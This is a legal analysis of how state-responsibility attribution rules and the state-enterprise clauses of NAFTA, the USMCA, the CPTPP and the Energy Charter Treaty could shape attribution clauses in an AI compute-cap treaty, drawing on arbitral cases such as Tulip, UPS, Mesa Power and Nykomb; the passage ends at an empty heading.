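# State-Owned Enterprise Rules in Trade and Energy Treaties as Models for Attribution Clauses in an AI Treaty

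## How states answer for companies under international law

The law of state responsibility determines when a state has broken an international obligation and what it then owes to those it has wronged. Its general rules apply to obligations under both treaties and custom, the unwritten law that binds states through their settled practice. Courts and governments usually take these rules from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), known as the ILC Articles. The Commission is a body of jurists that writes down and develops international law for the United Nations. States never turned the ILC Articles into a treaty, but tribunals commonly treat their rules on attribution, which determine whose conduct counts as a state's, as a record of custom.

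Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. Damage and bad intent matter only if the particular obligation requires them. For example, a state that has promised to enact a uniform law and fails to do so is in breach even if nobody can show a loss.

The first condition exists because a state can act only through people, so the law has to specify whose conduct counts as the state's. The conduct of private persons is not, as such, the conduct of the state. The International Law Commission gave two reasons for not holding a state responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. A state should be responsible only for what it does as an organisation, and people who act on their own account should keep their autonomy.

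Primary rules of international law set out what a state must or must not do. Secondary rules, which include the rules of attribution, determine whether a state has broken a primary rule and what follows if it has. For example, a primary rule requires a host state to protect foreign embassies on its soil. If a crowd of private citizens storms an embassy while the police look on, the secondary rules do not turn the crowd's act into an act of the state. But the police are part of the state, so their inaction is the state's own conduct and breaches its duty to protect the embassy. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held Iran responsible for this kind of inaction after the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran.

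Treaty drafters who want a state to answer for a company can therefore use either kind of rule. They can write a special rule of attribution that makes the company's acts count as the state's, which prevails over the customary rule under the principle of *lex specialis*. Or they can leave attribution alone and give the state a duty to ensure that the company behaves in a certain way. The state then breaches the treaty by its own failure, as the host state does in the embassy case.

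### The three customary tests

The ILC Articles contain several routes to attribution. Three come up most often in disputes between foreign investors and states, according to *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*, Viñuales's survey of how tribunals have applied the rules.

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, parliaments, courts, the police, and their provincial and local counterparts. Whether a body is an organ depends first on domestic law, but a government cannot escape responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as one. Anything an organ does in an official capacity is the state's conduct, including signing or breaking a commercial contract.

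Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but to which domestic law gives some governmental power. The International Law Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. The company's conduct is attributed to the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys rolling stock. Likewise, the conduct of a private security firm that runs a prison is attributed to the state when the firm detains and disciplines inmates. The grant of power is enough, so nobody needs to show that the government steered the company. However, the law must specifically grant public authority, so an ordinary operating licence, which merely permits an activity, would fall short.

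Article 8 covers people and companies with no official status. Their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct complained of. The International Court of Justice considered how much control is required in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had financed and supported the contra rebels. The court found that heavy subsidies and general dependence on the United States did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser standard of "overall control" over armed groups. The Commission pointed out that the chamber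 was dealing with individual guilt and the law of armed conflict, not state responsibility. Investment tribunals have continued to use the stricter standard, including in the case described next.

The Commission starts from the principle that international law generally treats state-owned companies as separate from the state. Even when a state founds, owns, and in that sense controls a company, the company's conduct is presumed not to be the state's. The exceptions are when the corporate form is a device for fraud, when the company exercises public powers, and when the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. In one case the Commission cites, a state oil company's seizure of property was not attributable to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure.

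### Why ownership is not enough: *Tulip v. Turkey*

The investment case *Tulip v. Turkey* is a good test of how far that presumption goes, because the state had about as much control over Emlak, a Turkish real estate investment trust, as a shareholder can have. TOKI, the state's housing agency, controlled most of Emlak's voting shares, most of Emlak's directors were TOKI employees, and the same man headed both organizations. Tulip, a Dutch company, had invested in a joint venture that had a contract with Emlak to build housing at Ispartakule, near Istanbul. Emlak terminated the contract in May 2010, and Tulip brought a claim against Turkey under the investment treaty between Turkey and the Netherlands. A tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, issued its award in March 2014.

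The tribunal found that Emlak was not a state organ under Article 4 because Turkish law treated it as an ordinary joint stock company under the commercial code. Tulip had argued that majority state ownership creates a presumption that a company is part of the state, and two earlier tribunals had given that argument some support. This tribunal saw no basis for such a presumption in international law. In its view, ownership might be relevant to attribution but could not make a separate company a state organ.

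The argument under Article 5 also failed. Emlak could get building permits more easily and buy public land on preferential terms, but the tribunal reasoned that these were privileges the company received, not governmental authority it exercised over others.

Article 8 was the difficult provision. The tribunal accepted that, by the standards of company law, TOKI and so the Turkish state controlled Emlak. It also accepted that TOKI may at times have used Emlak for the public purpose of spreading housing, and that Emlak's conduct in those instances would have been attributable to Turkey. The question was whether TOKI had used its control in this way when Emlak ended this contract. Tulip could point to a newspaper interview in which the head of both bodies explained the termination by saying, "We have to protect the public interest." The majority gave more weight to the minutes of Emlak's board,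 which recorded legal advice, long delays, and building work that was 10.17 per cent complete one day before the deadline. Emlak had already granted an extension of 471 days. The majority concluded that the board had acted for commercial reasons and that the termination was not attributable to Turkey.

One of the three arbitrators agreed with the result but dissented on Article 8, and the majority's reading is open to doubt. The majority asked whether TOKI had exercised control in a sovereign way, for a purpose of state, rather than as any majority shareholder might. Article 8 contains no such condition. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, where a state has authorised the conduct, it does not matter whether the conduct involves governmental activity. On a more literal reading, proof that TOKI had ordered the termination would have been enough, whatever its motive.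 That reading would probably not have helped Tulip, since the majority found no evidence of any instruction, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose government gives it orders for commercial reasons.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, records that all of Tulip's claims failed and that a later attempt to annul the award also failed.

### Three treaties with rules of their own

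The customary tests leave much state business uncovered, since state companies mostly buy, sell and invest. Three treaties contain rules for these activities.

The oldest is the Energy Charter Treaty, signed in December 1994 to promote energy cooperation after the break-up of the Soviet Union. It protects foreign investors in the energy sector and lets them take the host state to arbitration. Its members once included the European Union, most EU states, Japan, Turkey, Switzerland and much of the former Soviet Union, but membership has been shrinking. The EU's withdrawal took effect in June 2025. *Finland Proposes Withdrawal From The Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), a note by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, counts 41 states left from an original total of more than 50, including seven that have given notice to leave. Many withdrawing governments objected that the treaty protects investment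 in fossil fuels, so their departures don't show dissatisfaction with Article 22, its provision about state companies. Article 22 leaves governments free to own energy companies but, according to the *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty*, is meant to stop them from using the companies they control to get round the treaty. The concern is understandable because a foreign investor's buyer, pipeline operator or joint venture partner may well belong to the host government.

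The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a general trade agreement in force since 2018. Its twelve members are Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Costa Rica has completed its accession, but Radio New Zealand's *Costa Rica becomes 13th member of CPTPP* (2026) reports that its membership will not take effect before the second half of 2027. China has applied to join. In November 2026 the members agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026).

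Chapter 17 of the CPTPP covers state-owned enterprises, which are roughly commercial companies that a government owns or controls, though the exact test differs from treaty to treaty. *What does the CPTPP mean for state-owned enterprises?*, a guide from Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, explains the reasoning behind the chapter. State companies had become more prominent in world trade, especially in the Asia-Pacific, and many competed with private firms while receiving cheap finance or lenient regulation from their governments. A tariff cut is worth little to an exporter whose main rival abroad is a company that the local government supports. Canada also wanted to keep running its post office and public broadcaster as before. The members therefore agreed to ensure that their enterprises compete fairly in commercial markets, while keeping room for public services at home.

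The United States, Mexico and Canada signed the USMCA in November 2018, and it replaced the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in July 2020. Chapter 22 draws on the CPTPP and on NAFTA, which already had some rules for state enterprises and official monopolies. Global Affairs Canada's *State-owned enterprises and designated monopolies chapter summary* describes the same aim of a level playing field and the same reservation for public services. In July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA for a further term. The agreement remains in force, and National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) explains that the three governments will review it every year until it expires in 2036, unless they extend it or end it sooner.

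### The problem for AI

Negotiators of a treaty that limits the development of AI, say by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, would face the same difficulty as the negotiators of these treaties, because companies do much of the work and their ties to governments vary. A state may hold a majority of the shares, or a tiny stake that carries a veto or a seat on the board, often called a golden share or special share. It may be a developer's most important customer, through defence or public-service contracts. Or it may have no shares or contracts and still supervise the company politically, through officials whose wishes the managers have learned to anticipate. No government proposal or published paper appears to have applied the three treaties' rules on state companies to AI, so the comparison is an analogy that has to be justified by its own reasoning.

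Suppose a developer trains a model above the cap. Under the customary tests, majority ownership alone does not make the state responsible, and Tulip lost on stronger facts than most claimants will have. Article 5 is a poor fit because training a model is not in itself an exercise of governmental power. Under a contract, the state is responsible if a ministry ordered the forbidden training run, but probably not if it merely bought the finished product. If the state holds a special share, the complaint would often be that it did not use its veto. That is a failure to act by the state's own officials, and as in the embassy case, it is wrongful only if a primary rule required them to step in. Political supervision is the hardest link to deal with, because general dependence does not satisfy Article 8 and specific orders may leave no written record.

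Any of these links could matter to the other parties, who will want to know whether a rival government is using a company to do what that government has promised not to do. The treaty's drafters would have to either specify in the text which links make a state responsible for a developer or rely on the customary tests. Under those tests, a complaining state would need proof of the dealings between a government and a company over a particular training run.

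## When a treaty's own rule replaces the customary rules

Negotiators who write their own rule about state-linked companies need to know whether it will replace the customary tests, add to them or leave them unchanged. Article 55 of the ILC Articles is the starting point, and a handful of investment disputes show how tribunals have applied it.

### What Article 55 requires

Under Article 55, the ILC Articles do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules of international law govern the conditions for a wrongful act or its consequences. Attribution is one of those conditions. The words "to the extent" allow a treaty to replace only some of the customary rules. It can change one of the customary attribution tests and keep the others, or change all of them and leave the rules on reparation alone.

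According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a treaty rule replaces a general rule only if there is "some actual inconsistency" between them or a "discernible intention" that one should exclude the other. Covering the same subject is not enough. The commentary cites *Neumeister v. Austria*, a 1974 judgment on the European Convention on Human Rights, as an example. The Convention had a specific provision on compensation for unlawful detention and a general provision on compensation. The European Court of Human Rights refused to let the specific provision replace the general one, because that would have defeated the Convention's purpose.

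The International Court of Justice used stricter language in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide committed by Bosnian Serb forces. Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and territory, so the Court should assess Serbia's effective control over the operations as a whole. The Court kept its test from the Nicaragua case, which assesses control in relation to the particular acts. It held that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act in the absence of a "clearly expressed *lex specialis*".

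The two formulas may differ, because a tribunal can infer an intention from a treaty's structure, while "clearly expressed" suggests that it should look for actual words. The judgment also means that the gravity of a subject does not loosen the customary tests. Genocide did not justify a special rule, so a tribunal is unlikely to invent one for AI just because the stakes are high.

### NAFTA's rule on delegated authority

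Chapter 15 of NAFTA, the agreement that the USMCA replaced, contained a leading candidate for a special rule. Under Article 1503(2), each government "shall ensure", by regulation, supervision or other measures, that its state enterprises act consistently with the government's own obligations on investment and financial services. This duty applies only where the enterprise exercises "regulatory, administrative or other governmental authority" that the government has delegated to it. The article's examples are the powers to expropriate, grant licences, approve commercial transactions, and impose quotas, fees or other charges.

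A parallel provision, Article 1502(3)(a), covers monopolies, including private ones. Other parts of the chapter govern commercial conduct and, for example, bar state enterprises from discriminating when they sell to foreign-owned businesses. NAFTA let foreign investors take a government to arbitration under the provisions on delegated authority, but not under the commercial ones.

In *UPS v. Canada*, the American courier company UPS complained about its competitor Canada Post. According to the NAFTA tribunal's *Award on the Merits* (2007), Canada Post had a legal monopoly on letters and also competed for parcels, both directly and through Purolator, a courier firm of which it owned about 96 per cent. UPS said Canada Post let its own courier business and Purolator use the letter network on terms UPS could not get, and had denied a contract to a UPS subsidiary in retaliation for the claim.

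UPS argued first that Canada Post was a state organ under Article 4. If it was, its commercial decisions would be Canada's acts too. The statute that created Canada Post in 1981 describes it as an agent of the Crown and "an institution of the Government of Canada", and a World Trade Organization panel had already treated its postal rates as a governmental measure. Canada argued that NAFTA had displaced the customary rules. It did not dispute the rules themselves or most of what UPS said about Canada Post's status.

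The tribunal agreed with Canada, although it accepted that NAFTA's investment obligations, read alone, could well cover Canada Post. It reasoned from the structure of the agreement. Chapter 15 distinguishes the government from the enterprise and places the duty on the government. If Canada Post counted as the government, it would have to ensure its own compliance, which the tribunal found "certainly very odd". The limit to delegated authority would also have no effect, since the investment chapter would bind Canada Post in everything it did. And investors could arbitrate commercial complaints that the drafters had kept out of investor arbitration. The tribunal concluded that Chapter 15 was a *lex specialis* regime and that Article 4 did not apply. It rejected the argument under Article 5 on the same grounds, except when Canada Post actually exercised governmental authority.

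That left UPS with NAFTA's own rule. The tribunal interpreted "shall ensure" as an obligation of result, so supervising Canada Post well would not excuse Canada if Canada Post misused delegated power. But UPS had to show that Canada Post was using such power. Canada conceded this for the collection of customs duties. The tribunal held that decisions about the letter network were commercial, like the railway company's ticket sales in the Commission's example. It did not decide whether governmental authority must be coercive, meaning that its exercise alone binds others, though it thought the argument for that view was strong. A majority of the tribunal dismissed all of UPS's claims, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, a summary of cases under the agreement.

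The special NAFTA rule therefore narrowed Canada's responsibility. Without it, UPS would have had a respectable argument that Canada Post's commercial decisions were Canada's acts under Article 4.

### *Mesa Power* and the return of Article 5

The same rule came up in *Mesa Power v. Canada*. According to the NAFTA tribunal's *Award* (2016), Ontario ran a programme in which a public body, the Ontario Power Authority, signed contracts of 20 or 40 years to buy renewable electricity at a guaranteed price. The authority ranked the applications, and Mesa, an American wind developer with four projects in the province, did not get a contract. Mesa challenged the conduct of the authority and of two other electricity bodies, Hydro One and the Independent Electricity System Operator. Canada accepted that it was responsible for the Ontario government's conduct but denied that it was responsible for the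 conduct of these three bodies.

The tribunal first ruled out Article 4. All three bodies were separate corporations, and the power authority was not an agent of the Crown under the law that created it. The tribunal then found that all three were state enterprises. Ontario's energy minister, for example, appointed the power authority's directors, could dismiss them, and approved its business plan. Article 1503(2) therefore applied, and the tribunal held that it excluded Article 5.

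The tribunal also declined to consider Article 8, holding that Article 1503(2) governed attribution. This mattered because Mesa had come to rely mainly on Article 8, and the power authority had created the programme on the minister's formal direction.

The tribunal still had to decide what "governmental authority" meant, because NAFTA does not define it. It went back to Article 5, which uses the same phrase, and adopted earlier tribunals' reading of it as the use of sovereign powers. A rule that a treaty has displaced can still help interpret the rule that replaced it. Viñuales considers this a correct use of the *lex specialis* principle, since treaty interpreters may take account of other rules that bind the parties.

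The minister's direction was decisive on this test because it had told the power authority to create the programme and to write rules that applicants would have to follow. The tribunal concluded that the authority exercised delegated governmental power when it ranked the applications, released the rankings and awarded the contracts, so these acts were attributable to Canada. Mesa still lost because a majority found that Canada had not breached its obligations, according to *NAFTA tribunal dismisses claims against Canada on green energy Feed-In Tariff program*, a report by the sustainable development think tank IISD.

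The finding on attribution fits awkwardly with the tribunal's classification of the programme as government procurement, which exempted it from NAFTA's rules against discrimination. Procurement is purchasing, which the Commission lists as an example of what is not governmental authority. The tribunal explained that the contracts resulted largely from the ranking process, which the minister had set in motion. That is defensible, but it makes the outcome depend on how a tribunal describes the act. By analogy, a state-owned company would probably be exercising governmental authority when it ranked applicants for time on a national computing cluster, but probably not when it trained its own AI model on the cluster.

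### Similar clauses, different treatment

Other tribunals have dealt with similar wording less systematically. In *Genin v. Estonia* (2001), the Estonia–United States investment treaty had a clause much like Article 1503(2). The tribunal relied on it to conclude that Estonia was the right respondent to a complaint about its central bank, the Bank of Estonia. As Viñuales points out, the tribunal did not describe the clause as a special rule of attribution. It had little reason to, because a central bank that regulates other banks exercises governmental authority on almost any test.

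In *Al Tamimi v. Oman*, an American investor had leased a limestone quarry through his companies from the state-owned Oman Mining Company. The company ended the leases and the police confiscated the mining facilities. He claimed around US$560 million from Oman, according to IISD's *Tribunal dismisses all claims by U.S. mining investor against Oman*. The trade agreement between the United States and Oman applied a government's investment obligations to a state enterprise "when it exercises" delegated regulatory, administrative or other governmental authority. The tribunal applied that provision instead of the customary rules and found that the mining company's acts were not attributable to Oman, the New York Law Journal (2015) reported.

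Milanovic (2020), an international lawyer, criticizes the reasoning in ICSID's *Award* (2015) in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*. He explains that the tribunal thought the provision was broader than the customary rule in Article 5, because it mentioned regulatory and administrative authority as well as governmental authority, but narrower than custom as a whole, because it excluded attribution based on state control under Article 8. Milanovic sees no real difference between the three kinds of authority. He also thinks the tribunal misunderstood Article 8. It seems to have assumed that state ownership would be enough for attribution under that article, and to have excluded the article to avoid so sweeping a result. But *Tulip* shows that state ownership alone is not enough.

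In *InterTrade v. Czech Republic* (2012), the investor tried to use EU law as a special rule to widen state responsibility. It complained that a tender run by a body the Czech state had established was unfair. The European Commission had classified that body as a "public contracting entity" under an EU directive and concluded that its handling of the tender put the Czech Republic in breach of EU law. The tribunal held that EU law did not decide attribution under an investment treaty. It applied Article 5, and a majority found that the tender was not attributable to the state.

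Viñuales agrees with that result because the EU directive and the investment treaty impose separate obligations on separately defined sets of bodies. By the same reasoning, the CPTPP's definition of a state-owned enterprise, for example, would not determine whose conduct counted as a state's under an AI treaty unless the negotiators adopted that definition.

### Did the NAFTA rule displace anything?

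Both NAFTA tribunals assumed that Article 1503(2) was a rule of attribution. Viñuales finds that plausible but thinks it at least as plausible that the article is a primary rule. If so, it operates at a different level from the customary tests and cannot displace them, and more of the enterprises' conduct might have been attributable to Canada. He notes that two tribunals have interpreted a similar provision, Article 22 of the Energy Charter Treaty, as a primary rule.

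The text of NAFTA strongly supports reading Article 1503(2) as an obligation rather than a rule of attribution. The article uses the obligatory words "shall ensure" and does not mention attribution or responsibility. Article 1116, NAFTA's arbitration provision, lets an investor claim that a government has breached an obligation under Article 1503(2), and a rule of attribution cannot be breached. Even the NAFTA tribunal in *UPS* described Article 1503(2) as an obligation of result.

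Milanovic reaches a similar position by different reasoning. He defines a special rule of attribution as one that depends on the particular obligation and departs from the general rules on whose conduct makes the state responsible. A positive rule adds to the people and companies whose conduct counts, and a negative rule removes some of them. He classifies the rules applied in *UPS* and *Mesa Power* as negative, but he doubts that the treaty texts required them and knows of no treaty that contains a truly clear statement of a special rule. He thinks tribunals should generally prefer another reading if one is available, because general rules of attribution hold international law together and it is hard to explain why they should differ from one subject to the next.

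Milanovic is equally sceptical of the Commission's own examples. The Commission suggested that the UN Convention against Torture attributes conduct to states more narrowly than customary law does, because its definition of torture requires some involvement by an official. Milanovic replies that the definition limits what the Convention prohibits and does not change whose conduct is attributable to the state. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held that a member of a rebel group governing territory could commit torture within that definition, although the rebels' acts were not attributable to any state.

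A World Trade Organization dispute over Chinese subsidies further supports his view. The subsidies agreement applies to financial contributions by "a government or any public body". The panel that first heard the case treated this phrase as a special attribution rule and counted any state-controlled entity as a public body, with ownership as the main sign of control. The Appellate Body, which reviews panel rulings, disagreed in 2011. It found that the concept of a public body essentially matched Article 5 and that ownership alone was not enough. The same words could thus be read either as a special rule or in line with custom.

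Neither author's argument fully refutes *UPS*, however. Viñuales concludes too quickly that Article 1503(2), as a primary rule, displaces nothing. The Commission accepts in its commentary that a treaty may impose obligations on a state and define the state for that purpose differently from the general rules. A primary rule can therefore show that its drafters intended to exclude a customary test. Whether NAFTA's drafters intended this is a separate question for each test, because Article 55 allows displacement only "to the extent" that a special rule governs.

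There is good evidence that NAFTA's rules displace Article 4 for Canada's state enterprises. For the purposes of the rule on discriminatory sales, NAFTA's annex defines these enterprises as Crown corporations, the category to which Canada Post belongs. The drafters evidently had such bodies in mind and gave them their own, lighter duties, which would have little point if Article 4 treated the same bodies as part of the government. This falls short of a "clearly expressed" special rule, but it shows a discernible intention to displace Article 4. The *UPS* award came three months after the Bosnian judgment, but on *lex specialis* the tribunal relied on Article 55 and the structure of the treaty and did not address the Court's stricter phrase.

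Article 5 of the ILC Articles hardly conflicts with the NAFTA rule, because both concern the exercise of governmental authority. The NAFTA tribunal in *Mesa Power* said that applying the ILC Articles would make a state enterprise's discriminatory sales attributable to the state, and so let investors arbitrate complaints that NAFTA had excluded. This concern does not justify excluding Article 5, because an ordinary sale is not an exercise of governmental authority and so would not be attributable under that article.

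The case for excluding Article 8 is the weakest. Article 1503(2) does not deal with a government that orders a company to do something commercial, and the tribunal gave no separate reason for setting Article 8 aside. A rule about delegated power and a rule about instructions can apply together without contradiction. On the Commission's test, that should be enough to keep both, even though Canada could have argued that Chapter 15 was meant to settle the whole relationship between governments and their enterprises.

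### Wording that displaces, adds or leaves alone

The cases suggest that drafters should state the effect they want. To displace a customary test, they need to refer to responsibility and exclude the alternatives. Milanovic's example is a treaty declaring that states "shall not be responsible" for conduct in certain circumstances. An AI treaty could provide that a state-owned developer's conduct is attributable to a party only when the developer exercises authority that the party has delegated to it. The word "only" would stop Articles 4 and 8 from applying to those developers, and would probably make states responsible for less conduct than they are under custom.

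A clause that adds to custom would be a positive rule in Milanovic's sense. For instance, the parties could agree that each shall *also* be responsible for any training run conducted by a developer in which it holds most of the shares. That would reverse the customary presumption that a state-owned company is separate from the state. Without "also" or a similar word, a state could argue that majority ownership was now the only test, and that it was therefore not responsible for a private developer acting on its instructions.

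A clause that only regulates what states must do should not change the customary tests. One example is a duty to ensure that no developer on a party's territory exceeds a computing cap. Another is a definition of covered developers, the companies to which the treaty's duties relate, as long as it only sets the scope of those duties.

In *UPS* and *Mesa Power*, the tribunals set custom aside because the treaty combined a duty to ensure with a limit to delegated authority, even though it did not expressly exclude the customary rules. The CPTPP and the USMCA contain similar clauses, so negotiators who copied one of them into an AI treaty would inherit the problem. If a ministry ordered a state-owned laboratory to train a model above the cap, the copied clause would not apply, because the laboratory would not be exercising delegated authority. The state would ordinarily be responsible for the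 training run under Article 8 because it gave the order. But on the reasoning in *Mesa Power*, the state could argue that the clause had displaced Article 8 as well. The order would still be the state's own act, but if the treaty prohibited only training above the cap, the state could argue that giving an order is not training. Negotiators could close that gap with a savings clause stating that the customary rules of attribution remain in force.

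## Energy Charter Treaty Article 22

Article 22 of the Energy Charter Treaty, like NAFTA's state-enterprise chapter, requires governments to ensure that their companies behave in a certain way and has no savings clause for the customary tests. Yet in *Nykomb v. Latvia* (2003), the tribunal held Latvia responsible for a state-owned utility under the customary rules and remarked that it did not need Article 22. The NAFTA tribunals in *UPS* and *Mesa Power* later took a different approach. *Nykomb* leaves open what Article 22 adds to custom, and the experts who advised the two sides gave incompatible answers.

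### The five paragraphs

Under Article 22(1), each member state "shall ensure" that any state enterprise it maintains or establishes acts consistently with the state's obligations under Part III of the treaty. Part III protects foreign investors, for example by requiring fair and equitable treatment and by banning discrimination and uncompensated expropriation. The enterprises have no obligations under the treaty.

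This duty covers only activities "in relation to the sale or provision of goods and services in its Area". *Opinion of Adnan Amkhan*, which the head of legal affairs at the treaty's secretariat wrote in 2003 at Latvia's request, gives a clear example of a breach, in which a state enterprise supplies a service to domestic investors on better terms than to foreign ones.

Scholars dispute whether Article 22(1) also covers a state company's purchases. Amkhan thinks it does not, because the article names only sale and provision, while a similar clause, Article XVII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), names both purchases and sales. In *Legal Opinion*, written for the investor in *Nykomb*, Wälde (2005), a leading scholar of the treaty, takes the article to cover buying as well as selling. Amkhan's reading fits the text better, though the words "in relation to" leave some room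 for Wälde's where a utility buys power to resell it. This matters because the two best-known cases, *Nykomb* and *Petrobart*, were both about state companies that bought energy and did not pay what they owed.

The same wording in an AI treaty would cover a state-owned developer's sales of access to its models. It probably would not cover training runs, and it would not cover a run in a foreign data centre at all.

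The treaty does not define "state enterprise", which the *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty* attributes to the lack of an agreed international definition. Article XVII of the GATT offers little help. Wälde and Wouters (1996), in *State responsibility in a liberalised world economy*, note that an early American draft of that article covered any enterprise over whose operations a government exercised "a substantial measure of control", a phrase later replaced by "effective control". Tribunals have not had to settle how much control Article 22 requires, because the state clearly owned the companies in the leading cases. An AI developer in which a government holds a tenth of the shares and a veto would be a much harder case.

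Article 22(2) forbids a state to "encourage or require" its enterprises to act, within its area, inconsistently with the state's obligations under the rest of the treaty, such as the rules on competition and on energy in transit. It covers all of a state enterprise's activities there, including its purchases. But the government's duty is lighter, because it doesn't have to supervise the company and only has to refrain from encouraging or requiring violations.

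Article 22(3) returns to the stronger verb "ensure". A state that entrusts an entity with "regulatory, administrative or other governmental authority" must ensure that the entity uses that authority consistently with the whole treaty. This is close to Article 5 of the ILC Articles and to the NAFTA rule on delegated authority. Unlike the other paragraphs, it does not mention the state's area, so its wording would also cover a regulator or licensing body whose powers took effect abroad. It most obviously applies to bodies such as independent energy regulators. The AI equivalent would be a developer that a government had put in charge of testing or licensing other companies' models.

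Article 22(4) also bars a state from encouraging or requiring any entity to which it grants "exclusive or special privileges", including a private one, to act inconsistently with the state's treaty obligations. Wälde and Wouters would count privileges granted in effect as well as formally, by analogy with the GATT clause. On their reading, a government that kept out a company's competitors by refusing them licences would have given that company a privilege.

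Article 22(5) defines "entity" to include any enterprise, agency, other organisation or individual. This broad definition applies only to paragraphs (3) and (4), because (1) and (2) use the narrower term "state enterprise".

Paragraph 22(4) is the most interesting part of the article for AI because it uses the word "encourage". Political supervision of a private developer is hard to bring under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, and "encourage" sets a lower threshold. Encouragement is also the government's own act, so the company's conduct need not be attributed to the state. A government could breach a clause like this without giving an order if it gave a private laboratory sole use of a national computing cluster and then signalled that it would welcome a forbidden training run. The complaining state would still have to prove the encouragement, which may leave as little evidence as an order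 would.

### What the drafters rejected

The *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty* reproduces two simpler alternatives that the treaty's secretariat circulated in September 1992. Under one, a state that granted an entity exclusive or special privileges in energy, whether or not it owned the entity, would undertake that the entity "shall conduct its activities in a manner consistent with this Agreement". The other confirmed that governments could take part in the energy business directly or through "government-controlled investors", to whom they might grant privileges, and required these investors to act consistently with the agreement.

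The final text uses both ideas but applies the stronger one only to state enterprises. Governments must ensure that state enterprises comply, at least when they sell. For privileged companies, governments are only barred from encouraging or requiring violations, although the first draft would have imposed an equally strong duty for both. A government is therefore responsible for less when it works through a favoured private company than through one it owns. If an AI treaty used the same ranking, a government could get the lighter rule by choosing a private developer.

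The second draft also included obligations for the investors themselves, which is awkward in a treaty that only states sign. A related idea was to let investors bring arbitration claims directly against state enterprises. According to Wälde, who consulted some of the negotiators, the United States proposed this and Hungary opposed it. One of those negotiators admitted to remembering the talks poorly, so this account is weakly supported. Wälde and Wouters recall only that the chairman of a working group raised the idea and that no detailed discussion followed.

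### *Nykomb v. Latvia*

After independence in 1991, Latvia depended heavily on electricity from Russia and Lithuania and wanted private investors to build cogeneration plants, which produce heat and power together. A 1995 law promised small cogeneration plants twice the average electricity price. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's *Arbitral Award* (2003) records that Windau, a Latvian company, signed a contract in March 1997 to build a plant at Bauska and sell its surplus power to Latvenergo, the wholly state-owned national electricity company. The legislature then removed the right to the double price, and Latvenergo refused to pay it. The plant was ready in September 1999 but stood idle until February 2000, when it began selling power at 0.75 times the average price under an interim agreement. Nykomb, a Swedish company that had bought Windau in two stages, brought a claim against Latvia.

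Latvia's experts argued that Latvenergo was a separate company responsible for its own contracts. *Opinion of Prof. Ove Bring and Dr. Richard Happ* went through the customary tests and stressed that ownership alone is not enough for attribution. It also objected to Wälde's use of *Maffezini v. Spain*, an ICSID case about a state development company. At the jurisdiction stage, the tribunal in that case presumed from majority state ownership that the company was a state entity. But in its final award, it examined the company's acts one by one and attributed only the governmental ones to Spain.

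The tribunal found for Nykomb. Latvia was directly responsible for the laws that removed the double price. The government had also known that Latvenergo was refusing to pay and had let the breach continue. In November 1999 the cabinet ordered payment, but the Constitutional Court struck the order down, and the tribunal found no sign of further steps.

The tribunal also held that Latvenergo's own refusal was attributable to Latvia. Regulators set the average price and the law set the multiplier, so Latvenergo had no freedom to negotiate. The tribunal called Latvenergo "clearly an instrument of the State in a highly regulated electricity market" and said it did not need to rely on "the supplemental rule in Article 22 (1)" for this finding.

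This part of the award is hard to match with any one customary test. The tribunal cited none of the ILC Articles for it. Its description of Latvenergo as "a constituent part" of the state's organisation of the market resembles Article 4, while its stress on the lack of commercial freedom is closer to Article 8. The tribunal also thought it irrelevant whether Latvenergo had misread the law or ignored it, although a company that ignores the law is hardly acting on the state's instructions. But the result is consistent with *Tulip*, where the Turkish company's board had its own commercial reasons for ending the contract, whereas Latvenergo was not in a position to have such reasons. An AI developer that sells on an open market will usually look more like the Turkish company, even if the state owns all of it.

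On the merits, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce tribunal found discrimination, because Latvenergo was paying the double price to two other companies and Latvia could not explain the difference. Nykomb had claimed about 7 million lats and received 1.6 million, or US$2.9 million, according to UNCTAD's *Nykomb v. Latvia*. The tribunal also ordered Latvia to ensure that Latvenergo paid the double price for the rest of the eight-year period, until September 2007.

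So the customary rules still applied alongside a treaty clause much like the one that displaced them in *UPS*. One reason may be the way Nykomb argued its case. Its statement of claim, which Amkhan quotes, alleged a breach of Article 22(1), but Nykomb told the tribunal that the article created no separate claim and only clarified other provisions. The arguments for displacement are also weaker here than under NAFTA. Article 22(1) covers ordinary sales, so there was no sign that the drafters wanted to exclude all commercial conduct from the state's responsibility. Latvia might have argued that they had deliberately left out purchases, but the tribunal did not treat the article as exclusive.

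### What kind of rule is it?

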